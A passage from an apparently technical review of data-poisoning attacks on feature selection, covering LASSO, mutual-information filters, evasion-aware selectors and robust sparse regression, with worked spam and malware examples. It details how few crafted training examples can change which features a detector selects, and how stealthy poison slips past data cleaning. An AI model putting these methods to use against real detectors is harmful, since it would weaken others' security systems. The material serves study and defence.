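These tests show that someone with enough access can choose which features a LASSO model promotes or suppresses, but not that adding a few records would be enough. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) also distinguishes small changes to every record from arbitrary changes to a few. It found no clear result in the literature on how many irrelevant features an attacker could promote, or how many relevant ones they could suppress, by corrupting a given share of the records.

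Li, Lai and Cui did not test whether a classifier could be evaded after their poisoning attack. In principle, their attacker could promote the features that are easiest to change, which would combine the two halves of the attack that Xiao and colleagues proposed. How much easier this would make evasion depends on the final weights and the threshold as well as on which features are in the model.

### Does a fixed penalty exaggerate the damage?

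Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that Xiao and colleagues kept λ constant regardless of how many files the attacker added. A defender who retrains a detector can also choose a new λ, and a stronger penalty limits how far any training file can move the weights.

In the one-feature example, a ridge penalty can add 10 to the denominator of the formula for w. The weight before the attack is then 10/20 = 0.5. An added file with a value of 1 lowers it to 9/21, or about 0.43, a drop of 0.07 compared with 0.18 without the penalty. But the penalty also halves the weight learned without the attack, from 1 to 0.5. In a model with many features, a penalty that is too strong prevents the classifier from fitting the real pattern.

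The argument first appeared in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), which covered only the squared l2 penalty. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the same penalty with logistic regression on images in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), and called the earlier results "overly pessimistic". They added the l1 penalty and neural networks in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023).

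Their defender has a small set of trusted examples and chooses the λ that gives the lowest loss on them. The attacker knows these examples too, and picks poisoned ones that make the same loss as high as possible:

minimise over λ, maximise over the poisoned examples: loss on the trusted set

The model's weights still come from training on the poisoned data, so this problem still contains the training problem. The attack and the choice of λ now affect each other, whereas the earlier attack involved only one known value of λ.

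The 2023 experiments used pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 0s and 8s, with 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. The attacker replaced up to 35 percent of the training images. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways of setting the penalty for logistic regression:

| Penalty | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | low error | error rose sharply |
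| Tuned on clean data, then fixed | low error | error rose sharply |
| Very strong and fixed | higher error, especially on colour photographs | error rose moderately |
| Tuned on the trusted set during the attack | low error | error rose moderately |

The second row is close to what Xiao and colleagues did. In the last row, the chosen λ first grew as the attacker added more poisoned images, then levelled off.

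The l1 penalty gave about as much protection as the squared l2 penalty. This is somewhat surprising because, of the two, only the squared l2 penalty guarantees stable training, meaning that changing one example barely changes the model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute the result to the trusted examples, which let the defender adjust either penalty to the attack.

They also measured the stability of the selected features by computing Kuncheva's index on the pixels with the largest weights. The index fell as the share of poisoned images grew, with both penalties and on all three image collections. A very strong penalty kept the selection most stable, more so with l2 than with l1. Tuning λ on the trusted set usually gave an index between those for a very strong penalty and no penalty. The tuning minimises error, which sometimes makes the selection less stable.

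The reply therefore weakens the finding about error rates more than the finding about selection. A defender with trusted data can prevent much of the loss of accuracy, but the poisoner still changes which features are selected. On images, this change may do little harm because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. It matters more if someone wants to interpret the selected features, or if the new ones are easier for an attacker to alter.

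The protection depends on the trusted examples. Ordinary cross-validation cannot replace them because it takes its validation data from the training set. Every split may therefore contain poisoned examples. A larger trusted set did not always help, because it helps the attacker find poisoned examples that work on new data, under the worst-case assumption that the attacker can see the set. With a tuned penalty, smaller trusted sets gave lower error on two of the three image collections and higher error on the third.

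The new results may also be too optimistic. The method searches for the penalty and the poisoned examples at the same time, using approximate gradients, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the best solution. If it finds weaker attacks when λ can change, tuning will look more protective than it is. They also did not repeat the PDF experiment, which had far fewer training examples and used a different loss function. It is unknown how much of LASSO's rise from 2 to 20 percent a better choice of λ would have prevented.

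Raising λ can also make a LASSO-based detector easier to evade, because a stronger l1 penalty usually leaves fewer features in the model. These experiments did not measure that effect. A defender who expects both evasion and poisoning would have to test the tuned detector against altered malware as well as poisoned training data.

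## Two tests of mutual-information filters

The attack on LASSO simulated a classifier's training, but a poisoner who targets a filter does not have to. Many filters score features by mutual information, and the results of two studies seem to conflict. Liu and Ditzler poisoned the data used by seven of these filters, and classifiers that relied on the resulting features usually made more errors. Meymani and Razavi-Far attacked classifiers with and without feature selection, and found that ranking features by mutual information was one of the two methods that most consistently limited the loss of accuracy.

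### Mutual information from a table of counts

In the earlier example of 100 spam and 100 legitimate emails, the word "refund" gives these counts:

| | Spam | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "refund" | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Does not contain it | 70 | 100 | 170 |

Entropy measures how uncertain the label is. If a share p of the emails is spam, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

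Entropy is 1 bit when spam and legitimate mail are equally common and 0 when every email has the same label. Half of the 200 emails are spam, so the entropy is 1 bit before checking for "refund". The 30 emails that contain the word are all spam, so their entropy is 0. Of the other 170, 41 percent are spam, which gives an entropy of 0.977 bits. The average over all 200 emails is 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 0.977 = 0.83 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in entropy, here 1 − 0.83 = 0.17 bits. For "prize", which occurs in 20 spam emails and no legitimate ones, it is 0.11 bits.

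In *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) call ranking features by this number alone MIM, for mutual information maximisation, and note that it treats every feature as independent of the others. They also warn that the counts must be large enough. About 100 examples are plenty when the feature and the label each have two values, but probably too few when they have many.

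### How the first choice affects the rest

Most filters in this family use greedy forward selection, which never removes a feature once it is selected. They start with the feature that has the most mutual information with the label. From the second step on, mRMR scores each candidate by its mutual information with the label minus its average mutual information with the features already selected.

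Suppose four words have the following values in bits:

| Word | Information about the label | Shared with "refund" | Shared with "winner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.17 | | 0.01 |
| repayment | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| prize | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| winner | 0.05 | 0.01 | |

mRMR starts with "refund". In the second step, "repayment" scores 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03, "prize" scores 0.10 and "winner" scores 0.04, so mRMR adds "prize". Now suppose an attacker raises the first number for "winner" to 0.13, lowers the one for "refund" to 0.02, and changes nothing else. mRMR starts with "winner". "Prize" then scores only 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.03, while "repayment" scores 0.11 and takes the second place. The attacker manipulated two words, but the new pair has nothing in common with the old one.

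Brown and colleagues showed that many of these filters are versions of one formula:

score(F) = I(F; Y) − β Σ I(F; Fⱼ) + γ Σ I(F; Fⱼ | Y)

Y is the label, and both sums run over the features Fⱼ already selected. The last sum measures how much two features overlap among examples with the same label. It has a plus sign because correlated features can be useful together when they are more closely related within each class than overall. With k features already selected, the settings are:

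| Filter | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| MIM | 0 | 0 |
| MIFS | chosen by the designer | 0 |
| mRMR | 1/k | 0 |
| JMI | 1/k | 1/k |
| CIFE | 1 | 1 |

Liu and Ditzler tested the last four, along with three that do not fit the formula exactly. CMIM subtracts only the largest net overlap with any one selected feature. ICAP subtracts the sum of the positive net overlaps and ignores the negative ones. DISR is JMI with a correction for features that have many possible values. All seven select the same first feature, because there is no overlap to subtract until a feature has been selected.

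### An attack on the first choice

Liu and Ditzler (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR*, had designed an attack on mRMR alone. Their 2021 attack targets the starting point that all seven filters share. The attacker finds the feature with the most information about the label and picks another to replace it, which Liu and Ditzler call the "fake best" feature. The attack then works as follows:

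1. Start with a budget of one added example.
2. List the permitted combinations of values for the two features and the label, and work out how many copies of each to add within the budget. The aim is to raise the fake best feature's mutual information with the label and lower the true best feature's.
3. If the fake best feature now has more, stop. Otherwise, raise the budget by one and repeat step 2.

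Step 2 is an optimisation problem whose answers must be whole numbers. Liu and Ditzler allow fractional counts when solving it, then round the results. The problem may have several local solutions, so the attack can miss the best one and use more examples than necessary.

The attack may use only values that already occur in the data. In each added example, at least one of the two features must have a value that already occurs with the chosen label. For the remaining features, the attacker copies the values of a randomly chosen training example. Liu and Ditzler argue that this makes the poisoned examples indistinguishable from clean ones, but they did not test the claim with a detector.

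The stopping rule compares only two features. If the attack pushes the true best feature far down, a third feature could rank first instead of the fake best one the attacker chose. The attack would then have succeeded only in displacing the true best feature.

### Results on sixteen datasets

The 16 benchmark datasets had between 13 and 2,000 features and between 32 and 4,827 training examples. They included medical records and images, and none came from spam or malware detection. Liu and Ditzler selected 15 percent of the features in each dataset and averaged the results over 30 random resamplings. They assumed that the attacker had the training data and called this limited knowledge, although the limited-knowledge attacker in Xiao and colleagues' work did not have that data.

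Liu and Ditzler tried each of the other features as the fake best one, or only the 500 most informative when there were more than 500. They then used the Kuncheva index to compare the selections from clean and poisoned data. On five of the datasets, the most disruptive choice lowered the index to about 0.2. The less informative the fake best feature was originally, the more examples the attacker had to add. When an attack needed more poisoned examples than there were clean ones, they counted it as having no effect.

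They next measured the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree, using the selection with the lowest index in each case. The results for mRMR show how much the effect varied:

| Dataset | Clean examples | Added examples | Nearest-neighbour error | Decision tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| congress | 435 | 126 | 4.6% → 12.3% | 4.1% → 13.6% |
| wine | 134 | 54 | 10.9% → 21.0% | 10.5% → 24.8% |
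| splice | 2,382 | 1,888 | 10.6% → 16.4% | 5.1% → 16.8% |
| landsat | 4,827 | 381 | 11.2% → 11.9% | 10.4% → 10.8% |
| semeion | 1,195 | 768 | 22.6% → 20.4% | 24.9% → 26.4% |

Across the seven filters and 16 datasets, the error rose in 98 of 112 comparisons using the nearest-neighbour classifier and in 109 of 112 using the decision tree. The increase across datasets was statistically significant at the 1 percent level for every filter with both classifiers.

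These attacks needed a much larger share of poisoned examples than the attack on LASSO, where less than 5 percent was enough. On "splice", poisoned examples made up 44 percent of the final training set. Liu and Ditzler attribute this partly to their restrictions on the added examples, based on a comparison on four datasets with a simpler search without those restrictions. They also note that the attack has to change the distribution of the data, while other attacks only have to push individual examples across a classifier's boundary. Poisoned examples that look normal individually may still be conspicuous when they nearly double the training set.

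Adding so many examples also makes the errors harder to interpret. Each added example has a label chosen to suit two features, but its other values come from a training example that may have had a different label. For those other features, the attack works much like random mislabelling. Liu and Ditzler did not add the same number of randomly labelled examples for comparison, so some of the damage may have little to do with the fake best feature. They also do not say whether they trained the classifiers on the poisoned data or used it only to select the features.

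### How far the attack transfers

An attack transfers if it works against a system it was not designed for. It is unsurprising that this attack transfers between the seven filters, because they all start with the feature that it displaces. Liu and Ditzler say that the attack transfers "by design".

Of the seven filters, CIFE had the smallest increase in nearest-neighbour error, averaging 2.7 percentage points over the 16 datasets, and MIFS had the largest, at 4.4 points. With the decision tree, CIFE again had the smallest increase, at 4.2 points, and MIFS the largest, at 6.1 points. Both filters subtract the overlap with selected features, but only CIFE adds back the overlap within each class.

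Liu and Ditzler chose the most disruptive fake best feature separately for each filter, so these errors do not come from a single poisoned dataset. An attacker could do the same only by knowing which filter the defender used. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to make one choice for all the filters, and the average damage would probably be smaller.

The attack also depends on the order of the search. Backward elimination has no first choice to displace, and Liu and Ditzler say that it would require a new attack. MIM does have a first choice to displace, but its scores for the other features do not depend on that choice. In the example with four words, the attack would replace "refund" with "winner" in MIM's top two but leave "repayment" in place.

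However, poisoning can also affect MIM. In *Attack Transferability Against Information-Theoretic Feature Selection*, Gupta, Golota and Ditzler (2021) used a gradient-based attack, like the one on LASSO. On five datasets, the attack made the selections of MIM, MIFS and mRMR significantly less stable. This is better evidence of transfer because the attack did not rely on the first step of a greedy search.

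### Four reduction methods and five classifiers

Meymani and Razavi-Far asked whether reducing the number of features makes a classifier more or less robust. Their dataset covers advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are long-running intrusions, usually by well-resourced groups. It appears to be the collection that *A Study on the Importance of Features in Detecting Advanced Persistent Threats* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) describes. That collection has 2,086 malware files from 15 APT groups and a sixteenth class of 9,021 other malware files.

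They compared four ways to reduce the features:

- ranking by permutation importance, the same shuffling test that RESSAP uses to measure importance
- ranking by each feature's own mutual information with the label, which is MIM
- recursive elimination
- principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted sums that preserve most of the variation in the data

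PCA does not select features, because each weighted sum can still depend on all of them.

The first of three attacks flipped 5 or 15 percent of the training labels. The second planted a backdoor in 20 percent of the training data, so that the classifier would learn to respond to a trigger the attacker chose. The third changed only the test inputs, applying the same shift to each, in a weak and a strong version. This is a crude form of evasion, since a real evader can tailor the change to each file.

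Permutation importance gave the most consistent improvement, followed by mutual information, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the classifier. With support vector machines and decision trees, permutation importance helped or did no harm under every attack, though decision trees gained only marginally against poisoning. With the neural network, all four methods moderately reduced the loss of accuracy from poisoning and substantially reduced the loss from the shifted inputs.

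Random forests benefited least. Permutation importance helped against label flips, the backdoor and the strong shift, but hurt under the weak shift. Mutual information increased the loss of accuracy in every case except the strong shift. PCA made almost no difference against poisoning and hurt under both shifts, while recursive elimination hurt under most attacks.

For the nearest-neighbour classifier, none of the methods changed the accuracy lost through poisoning much. Mutual information reduced the loss from the shifts in both versions, and permutation importance reduced it most in the strong version. PCA made the loss from the shifts much worse in both.

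A classifier can have high accuracy on this dataset and still fail, because 81 percent of the files are "not APT". Giving every file that label is 81 percent accurate but identifies no APT groups. Meymani and Razavi-Far also report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of a class's files that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct. A classifier that labels every file "not APT" has a macro-F1 of about 0.06.

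With the neural network under the strong shift, recursive elimination appeared to help when measured by accuracy but to hurt when measured by macro-F1, perhaps because the classifier stopped recognizing some of the small groups. Macro-F1 can also change a great deal with a few files. The smallest group has only 23 files, so each one accounts for at least 4 percentage points of that group's recall, yet the group counts as much toward macro-F1 as the class with 9,021 files.

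### The mitigation score

All of these gains and losses are mitigation scores. Let a be the accuracy with all the features before the attack and a′ the accuracy under attack. Let s and s′ be the same two figures after feature reduction. The score is the drop without reduction minus the drop with it:

mitigation score = (a − a′) − (s − s′)

A positive score means that accuracy fell by less after reduction. It does not mean that the classifier was more accurate under attack:

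| | Before the attack | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Selected features | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The score here is 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10, but a defender who selects features ends up with lower accuracy both before and during the attack. Rearranging the formula shows why:

mitigation score = (s′ − a′) + (a − s)

The first part is the accuracy gained under attack, here −0.05. The second is the pre-attack accuracy lost through reduction, here 0.15. This loss raises the score, though it should count against the method.

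The score can also be negative for a method that helps. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 with all the features and from 0.95 to 0.83 with the selected ones. The score is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02, even though selection made the classifier more accurate both with and without the attack.

A classifier that ignores its input scores well on this measure. If the full classifier falls from 95 to 85 percent accuracy, one that always predicts "not APT" scores +0.10, because its accuracy stays at 81 percent whatever the attacker does to the training labels or the test inputs. None of the four methods is that extreme, but any method that discards useful features makes the classifier somewhat less dependent on its input.

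Meymani and Razavi-Far report scores without the accuracies under attack, so readers cannot tell which gains were real and which came from a weaker starting point. The scores measure how much a classifier's sensitivity to an attack changed with reduction. A designer choosing between two detectors would need to compare a′ with s′.

Scores are also hard to compare between classifiers. Unless the attack makes the reduced classifier more accurate, the score cannot exceed the accuracy lost without reduction, so a classifier that loses little cannot score high. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped labels at random on two collections of small images. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, logistic regression lost 5 to 7 percentage points of accuracy and a linear support vector machine lost 5 to 6, while a random forest lost less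 than 1.

If random forests were similarly robust on the APT data, feature reduction had little damage to repair, which would partly explain the poor scores. But random forests are not always so robust. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60 percent of the labels were wrong, and a support vector machine was more robust.

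Backdoors need a different measure, usually the attack success rate. This is the share of inputs from other classes that a classifier assigns to the attacker's class when they contain the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. Khan and Abusager added a small white square as the trigger to the corner of some training images and labelled them all as one class. On handwritten digits, this changed the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1 percentage point, but the attack success rate was at least 98 percent. Meymani and Razavi-Far instead used accuracy, macro-F1 and the mitigation score, which cannot show whether feature selection disabled the backdoor if the test files do not contain the trigger.

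Feature selection could disable a backdoor by removing the features that make up its trigger, but this depends on the data used for selection. In clean images of digits, the corner is nearly always black, so its pixels carry almost no information about the digit and a filter would drop them. Suppose that the ten digits are equally common and an attacker adds the square to 20 percent of the images, all from classes other than the target, and relabels them as the target. Each corner pixel then carries about 0.45 bits of information about the label. A filter that ranks pixels on the poisoned data would probably keep the corner and preserve the backdoor.

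### Attacks that ignore the selector

The two conclusions are compatible because the studies used different attacks and made different comparisons. Liu and Ditzler chose their poisoned examples to change which features the selector picks, whereas the APT experiment flipped labels without regard to the selector. This difference greatly affects mutual information.

The emails from the start of this section show how. The table gives the mutual information of each word with the label, in bits:

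| Training data | "refund" | "prize" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 15 percent of labels flipped at random (expected counts) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Four emails added that contain "refund" but not "prize", labelled legitimate | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Flipping 30 of the 200 labels at random removes more than half of each word's information, but a filter that keeps one word still picks "refund". Adding four well-chosen emails, about 2 percent of the final training set, is enough to put "prize" first.

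Random flips can still change a ranking when two features are almost tied or when the classes are small, as some of the APT groups are. But they usually add noise to every feature, while a targeted attack concentrates on the one or two that decide the outcome. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) similarly distinguishes attackers who can see the data from those who cannot. Some features are much less stable than others, so an attacker who can see the data looks for the least stable one and adds examples that make it seem strongly related to the label. Without the data, the attacker has to guess which feature to promote.

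The two studies also made different comparisons. Liu and Ditzler compared each filter on poisoned data with the same filter on clean data. They did not run the attack on a classifier that used all the features, so their results do not show that a defender would have been safer without selection. Meymani and Razavi-Far compared classifiers with and without selection, but the mitigation score does not show which was more accurate under attack. A mutual-information filter may therefore both reduce the harm from careless mislabelling and give a well-informed poisoner an additional target.

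Neither study tested an attack-aware selector under poisoning. The closest candidate is Wu and Li's evasion-aware version of mRMR, but its robustness measure is computed from the training data, so a poisoner could distort it by adding examples labeled benign that lie close to the malicious ones. Testing whether attack-aware selection helps would require designing the poison for each selector and comparing accuracy under attack across attack-aware selection, ordinary selection and no selection.

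## Selecting features from a partly poisoned training set

Feature selection methods designed against evasion assume that the defender acts first and the attacker responds. A poisoner acts before features are selected, so the defender has to choose them using training data that the attacker may have tampered with.

### What the defender can commit to

If the poisoner knows the selection method, the defender moves first by choosing that method. The attacker then adds examples, the method selects features, and the defender trains the classifier on them. An attacker who also plans to evade the classifier then moves again. The defender therefore has to compare selection methods by the features each would select from every training set the attacker could create. Comparing feature subsets on the data at hand, as WAFS does, is not enough.

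WAFS measures how many changes an evader needs. A similar measure for poisoning would be the smallest number of added examples that makes a method choose a harmful list of features. In the earlier example of a mutual-information filter that keeps one word, four emails were enough to replace "refund" with "prize". But the defender would have to calculate this number from clean data. If the attacker has already added 40 such emails, the same calculation measures how many more emails it would take to replace "prize", and a high number would falsely reassure the defender.

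No published experiment appears to run WAFS, SMA or FAFS on poisoned data and compare it with an ordinary selector. The available evidence comes from work on data cleaning, robust regression and LASSO.

### How poisoning distorts WAFS

WAFS ranks feature subsets by G + λS, where G is accuracy and S measures how hard the filter is to evade. It estimates both from the training data. Suppose that data contains 100 spam and 100 legitimate emails, and WAFS has already selected "refund", which occurs in all of the spam. The next candidates are "prize", which occurs in 60 spam emails, and "voucher", which occurs in 40. None of the three words occurs in legitimate mail. The filter flags any email that contains a selected word, so a spammer has to remove every selected word from an email to evade it. S, the average number of words removed per spam email, is 1.6 with "prize" and 1.4 with "voucher".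 G is 1 in both cases, so WAFS adds "prize".

Now an attacker sends 25 more spam emails that contain "refund" and "voucher" but not "prize". S becomes (160 + 25) / 125 = 1.48 with "prize" and (140 + 50) / 125 = 1.52 with "voucher", so WAFS adds "voucher" instead. This makes the filter easier for the original spam to evade, since those emails need an average of 1.4 changes with "voucher" and 1.6 with "prize". All 25 new emails are correctly labelled and G stays at 1, so a search for mislabelled examples would find nothing.

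The attacker can also lower G. Suppose they instead add 15 emails labeled "legitimate" that contain "prize" but neither of the other words. A filter that flags "prize" gets all 15 wrong, and G falls to 200/215 = 0.93. With λ at 0.5, "prize" scores 0.93 + 0.5 = 1.43 and "voucher" scores 1 + 0.5 × 1.4/1.6 = 1.44, so "voucher" is selected again. Training might give "prize" no weight, which would restore G, but a spammer would then only have to remove "refund", and S would fall to 1.

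Changing λ does not solve the problem. Raising it makes the choice depend more on S, which the first attack manipulates, and lowering it makes the choice depend more on G. We do not know how many emails an attacker would need against a realistic dictionary of several hundred words.

### Removing suspicious examples first

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) came closest to testing a defended selector, in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They used LASSO on three public datasets, covering spam, credit applications and votes in the US House of Representatives. For each dataset, they made two poisoned examples with the attack of Xiao and colleagues, mixed them with 40 genuine examples, and ran four outlier detectors. Three of the four gave the poisoned examples the highest outlier scores on every dataset. The attack tends to push feature values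 to the edge of the permitted range, where there is little genuine data.

Frederickson and colleagues then changed the attack to keep each poisoned example within a set distance of the nearest genuine one. In most cases the new examples no longer had the highest scores, and a defender would probably have kept them.

These examples also did less damage. In a simulation with two features, one unrestricted poisoned example among 50 genuine ones lowered accuracy from 96.1 to 87.8 percent. When the defender discarded any example too far from its nearest neighbour, the most damaging attack that got through lowered accuracy only to about 94 percent. That attack used the same distance measure as the detector, so cleaning the data helped even against a well-informed attacker.

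A strict detector will also discard genuine examples when the data change over time, as spam does. The study measured accuracy and outlier scores, but not whether LASSO kept the same features. Its defence cleans the data and then selects features with LASSO as usual, without any model of the attacker.

### Trimming the evidence for each feature

An odd example is easy to spot among two features, but not necessarily among thousands. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, argue that random noise in so many features can hide a corrupted example completely. They therefore built the protection into the selection itself. Their problem is known as robust sparse regression, and its model is

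y = Xβ\* + e

Each row of X holds the p feature values of one example, y holds the outcomes to predict, and e is random noise. Only k of the true weights β\* are nonzero. There are n genuine rows, and the attacker can add n₁ more with any feature values and outcomes. The aim is to select exactly the k features with nonzero weights, despite the attacker's rows. The method assumes a limit on how many rows the attacker controls and prepares for the worst they could do with them, rather than for a particular attack.

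A simple selector multiplies each example's feature value by its outcome and adds up the products. For a relevant feature, the products tend to have the same sign, so the total is far from zero. For an irrelevant one, they mostly cancel out. A single planted example can reverse the sign of the total. Ten products of 1 and one of −50 add up to −40, but if the selector discards the product with the largest absolute value, the rest add up to 10.

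For every feature, Chen and colleagues' algorithm discards the n₁ products with the largest absolute values and adds up the rest. It then keeps the k features with the largest absolute totals. It uses totals instead of averages, which gives the same ranking because it discards the same number of products for every feature.

An attacker who knows about the trimming can make planted products small enough to survive, but each survivor can be no larger in absolute value than the genuine product discarded in its place. Suppose no genuine product is larger than 3 in absolute value and the attacker controls 10 rows. Trimming removes at most 10 genuine products, which changes a feature's total by at most 30, and the surviving planted products change it by at most another 30. The attacker can therefore move any feature's total by at most 60 from its clean value.

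The algorithm finds the right features with high probability if the corrupted share of the data is at most of the order of

1 / (√k log p)

The number of genuine examples also has to be at least of the order of k log p, and no relevant weight can be too close to zero. Both bounds leave out constants, so they do not give a safe percentage for a particular dataset. They do show that, with the same p, the tolerance halves when the number of relevant features rises from 25 to 100.

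Exhaustive search, a more obvious method, does worse even with unlimited computing time. It tries every way of discarding n₁ rows and choosing k features, and keeps the combination with the smallest error. Chen and colleagues proved that an attacker can defeat it once n₁ reaches about 3n/(k + 1), which is 27 percent of n for 10 relevant features and 3 percent for 100. The attacker plants rows that perfectly fit a wrong model, in which an irrelevant feature replaces a relevant one. The search then gets a smaller error by keeping the planted rows and discarding genuine ones.

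They tested their algorithm on simulated data with 1,600 genuine examples and 4,000 features, of which 10 were relevant. It found more of the relevant features than LASSO did, especially when many rows were corrupt. Once the corrupted share reached about 4 percent, LASSO and the other methods they compared returned weights close to zero.

In *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (2013), the same researchers used the trimmed product in LASSO and proved that the result is robust too. Liu (2015) extended the idea to the elastic net in *Robust Elastic Net Regression*. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) introduced the first efficient method that tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted rows, so the tolerance no longer shrinks as the number of relevant features, k, grows. Liu and Novikov (2024) reduced the error further in *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic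 Designs*, but their strongest result needs at least on the order of k⁴/ε³ examples, where ε is the corrupted fraction. With 10 relevant features and 10 percent of rows corrupted, that is ten million examples, ignoring constant factors.

These guarantees are hard to apply to a spam filter. Chen and colleagues assume that features are independent, but words such as "refund" and "repayment" tend to occur together, so an irrelevant word that often accompanies a relevant one will also have a large total. Trimming can also remove much of the evidence for rare words. If "refund" occurs in 30 of 200 emails, its product is zero in the other 170. A defender who trims 20 products to guard against 20 planted emails discards two thirds of the evidence for the word.

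The guarantees also don't cover evasion. They concern the features that determine the outcome, and an attacker may find those easy to change.

### When only the outcomes are wrong

Much more corruption is tolerable if the attacker cannot touch the feature values. Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *Robust Lasso with missing and grossly corrupted observations*, assume that an unknown set of outcomes may be wrong by any amount but that X is clean. Their extended LASSO gives each example its own correction term eᵢ and minimises

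(1/2n)‖y − Xβ − √n e‖² + λ₁‖β‖₁ + λ₂‖e‖₁

The last penalty keeps most corrections at zero. A correction becomes nonzero only when an outcome is far from what the features predict, and it then absorbs the error that would otherwise distort the weights.

Nguyen and Tran proved that, for features drawn from a normal distribution, this method can find the correct features and the signs of their weights even when nearly all the outcomes are corrupt. It needs on the order of k log p log n examples, a factor of log n more than ordinary LASSO. In simulations with half of the outcomes corrupted, the method succeeded once the sample was large enough, but the errors were random rather than chosen by an attacker.

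The tolerance for nearly total corruption comes from assuming a weak attacker, such as a dishonest annotator who can mislabel emails but not write them. A spammer who sends emails is much stronger because they also control the words. Chen and colleagues proved that a broad class of methods, including ones very similar to the extended LASSO, can choose the wrong features if the attacker controls both the feature values and the outcome of a single row and can make them arbitrarily large.

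### Keeping the training data secret

In the PDF experiment by Xiao and colleagues, attackers with substitute data did about as well as those who had the real training files. However, *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* proves that keeping the training data secret can make a large difference to how well poisoning works against LASSO.

The proof compares two games that differ only in whether the attacker writes the poisoned rows before the training set is drawn or after seeing it. In both, the attacker knows the selection method and the data distribution, and can add only a limited number of rows with limited values. The attacker wins if the added rows change which features LASSO selects.

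By the theorem, for any number of added rows and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂ between 0 and 1, there is a selection problem in which no attacker who moves before the draw can win with probability above ε₁, but one who moves after it can win with probability at least ε₂. For example, ε₁ could be 1 percent and ε₂ could be 99 percent.

The difference comes from a hidden unstable feature, which is an irrelevant feature that happens to match the outcomes in one particular sample so well that a few poisoned rows would make LASSO select it. Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant features, each with an independent 0.3 percent chance of being unstable. The chance that at least one is unstable is about 95 percent. An attacker who sees the data can find it, while one who has to guess has a 0.3 percent chance of being right. The attacker can't promote all 1,000 features at once because the values are limited.

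The defender benefits from randomness that the attacker cannot see, as in the game that Farchi and colleagues analysed. Here the randomness comes from drawing the sample, so the defender does not have to use worse features to get it.

The experiments varied how much of the training set the attacker could see. With 300 examples and 500,000 random features, an attacker who saw none of the data needed considerably more poisoned rows on average to get a chosen feature selected than one who could see it. The results were similar on two medical datasets, each with thousands of genes and fewer than 200 patients, where even an attacker who saw half of the data could not identify the most unstable gene. On images of handwritten digits, the benefit of hiding the data shrank faster as the attacker saw more of it.

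This may explain why secrecy protected the PDF detector so little. The detector had only 114 keywords and 300 training files. A keyword that is unstable in one sample of files is probably unstable in another, so substitute data would reveal it. Secrecy should help most when there are many features, few examples and a lot of noise. Xiao and colleagues' attacker also aimed to raise the error rate, which does not require finding one particular feature.

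### Adding known weaknesses to LASSO

Ditzler and Prater (2017), in *Fine Tuning Lasso in an Adversarial Environment against Gradient Attacks*, come closest to giving LASSO an explicit model of the attacker. They treat an attack as a case of domain adaptation, where a model is trained on one kind of data and then applied to another. Their method combines the labelled training data and known weaknesses of the model in a single convex optimisation problem, which avoids the nested problems of the Stackelberg games. Because the problem is convex, a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

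They tested it on synthetic data and found a trade-off between accuracy and measures less affected by unequal class sizes. This is weak evidence that it would protect a real detector. The defender also has to know the weaknesses in advance, whereas a poisoner can look for new ones.

### Defences that leave the feature list alone

Two studies from 2026 examine poisoning in models that have no selection step. In January, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked ridge regression and neural networks with poisoned examples designed to look ordinary. Their attacker maximises

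α × error on clean data − (1 − α) × risk of detection

after rescaling the two terms so that neither dominates. The risk is lowest for examples whose outcomes lie about one standard deviation from the clean model's prediction, where many genuine examples also lie. Each of these examples does less damage than an extreme one, so the attacker uses more of them.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use, against an attacker who did not know which defence the model had. TRIM repeatedly keeps the training examples that fit best, SEVER removes those with unusual effects on the weights, and Huber regression reduces the influence of large errors. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of these defences made the predictions worse than having no defence. TRIM can fail for much the same reason as the exhaustive search that Chen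 and colleagues analysed. Once the poisoned examples have shifted the model, genuine ones may fit it worse, and TRIM discards them.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a replacement, BayesClean, which rejects examples according to how uncertain the model is about its predictions. It does better than the earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and uses many poisoned examples. Like TRIM and SEVER, it cleans the data but does not select features.

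In June, Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn from a series of datasets, one after another. After dataset t arrives, the new weights minimise

average loss on dataset t + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²\_H

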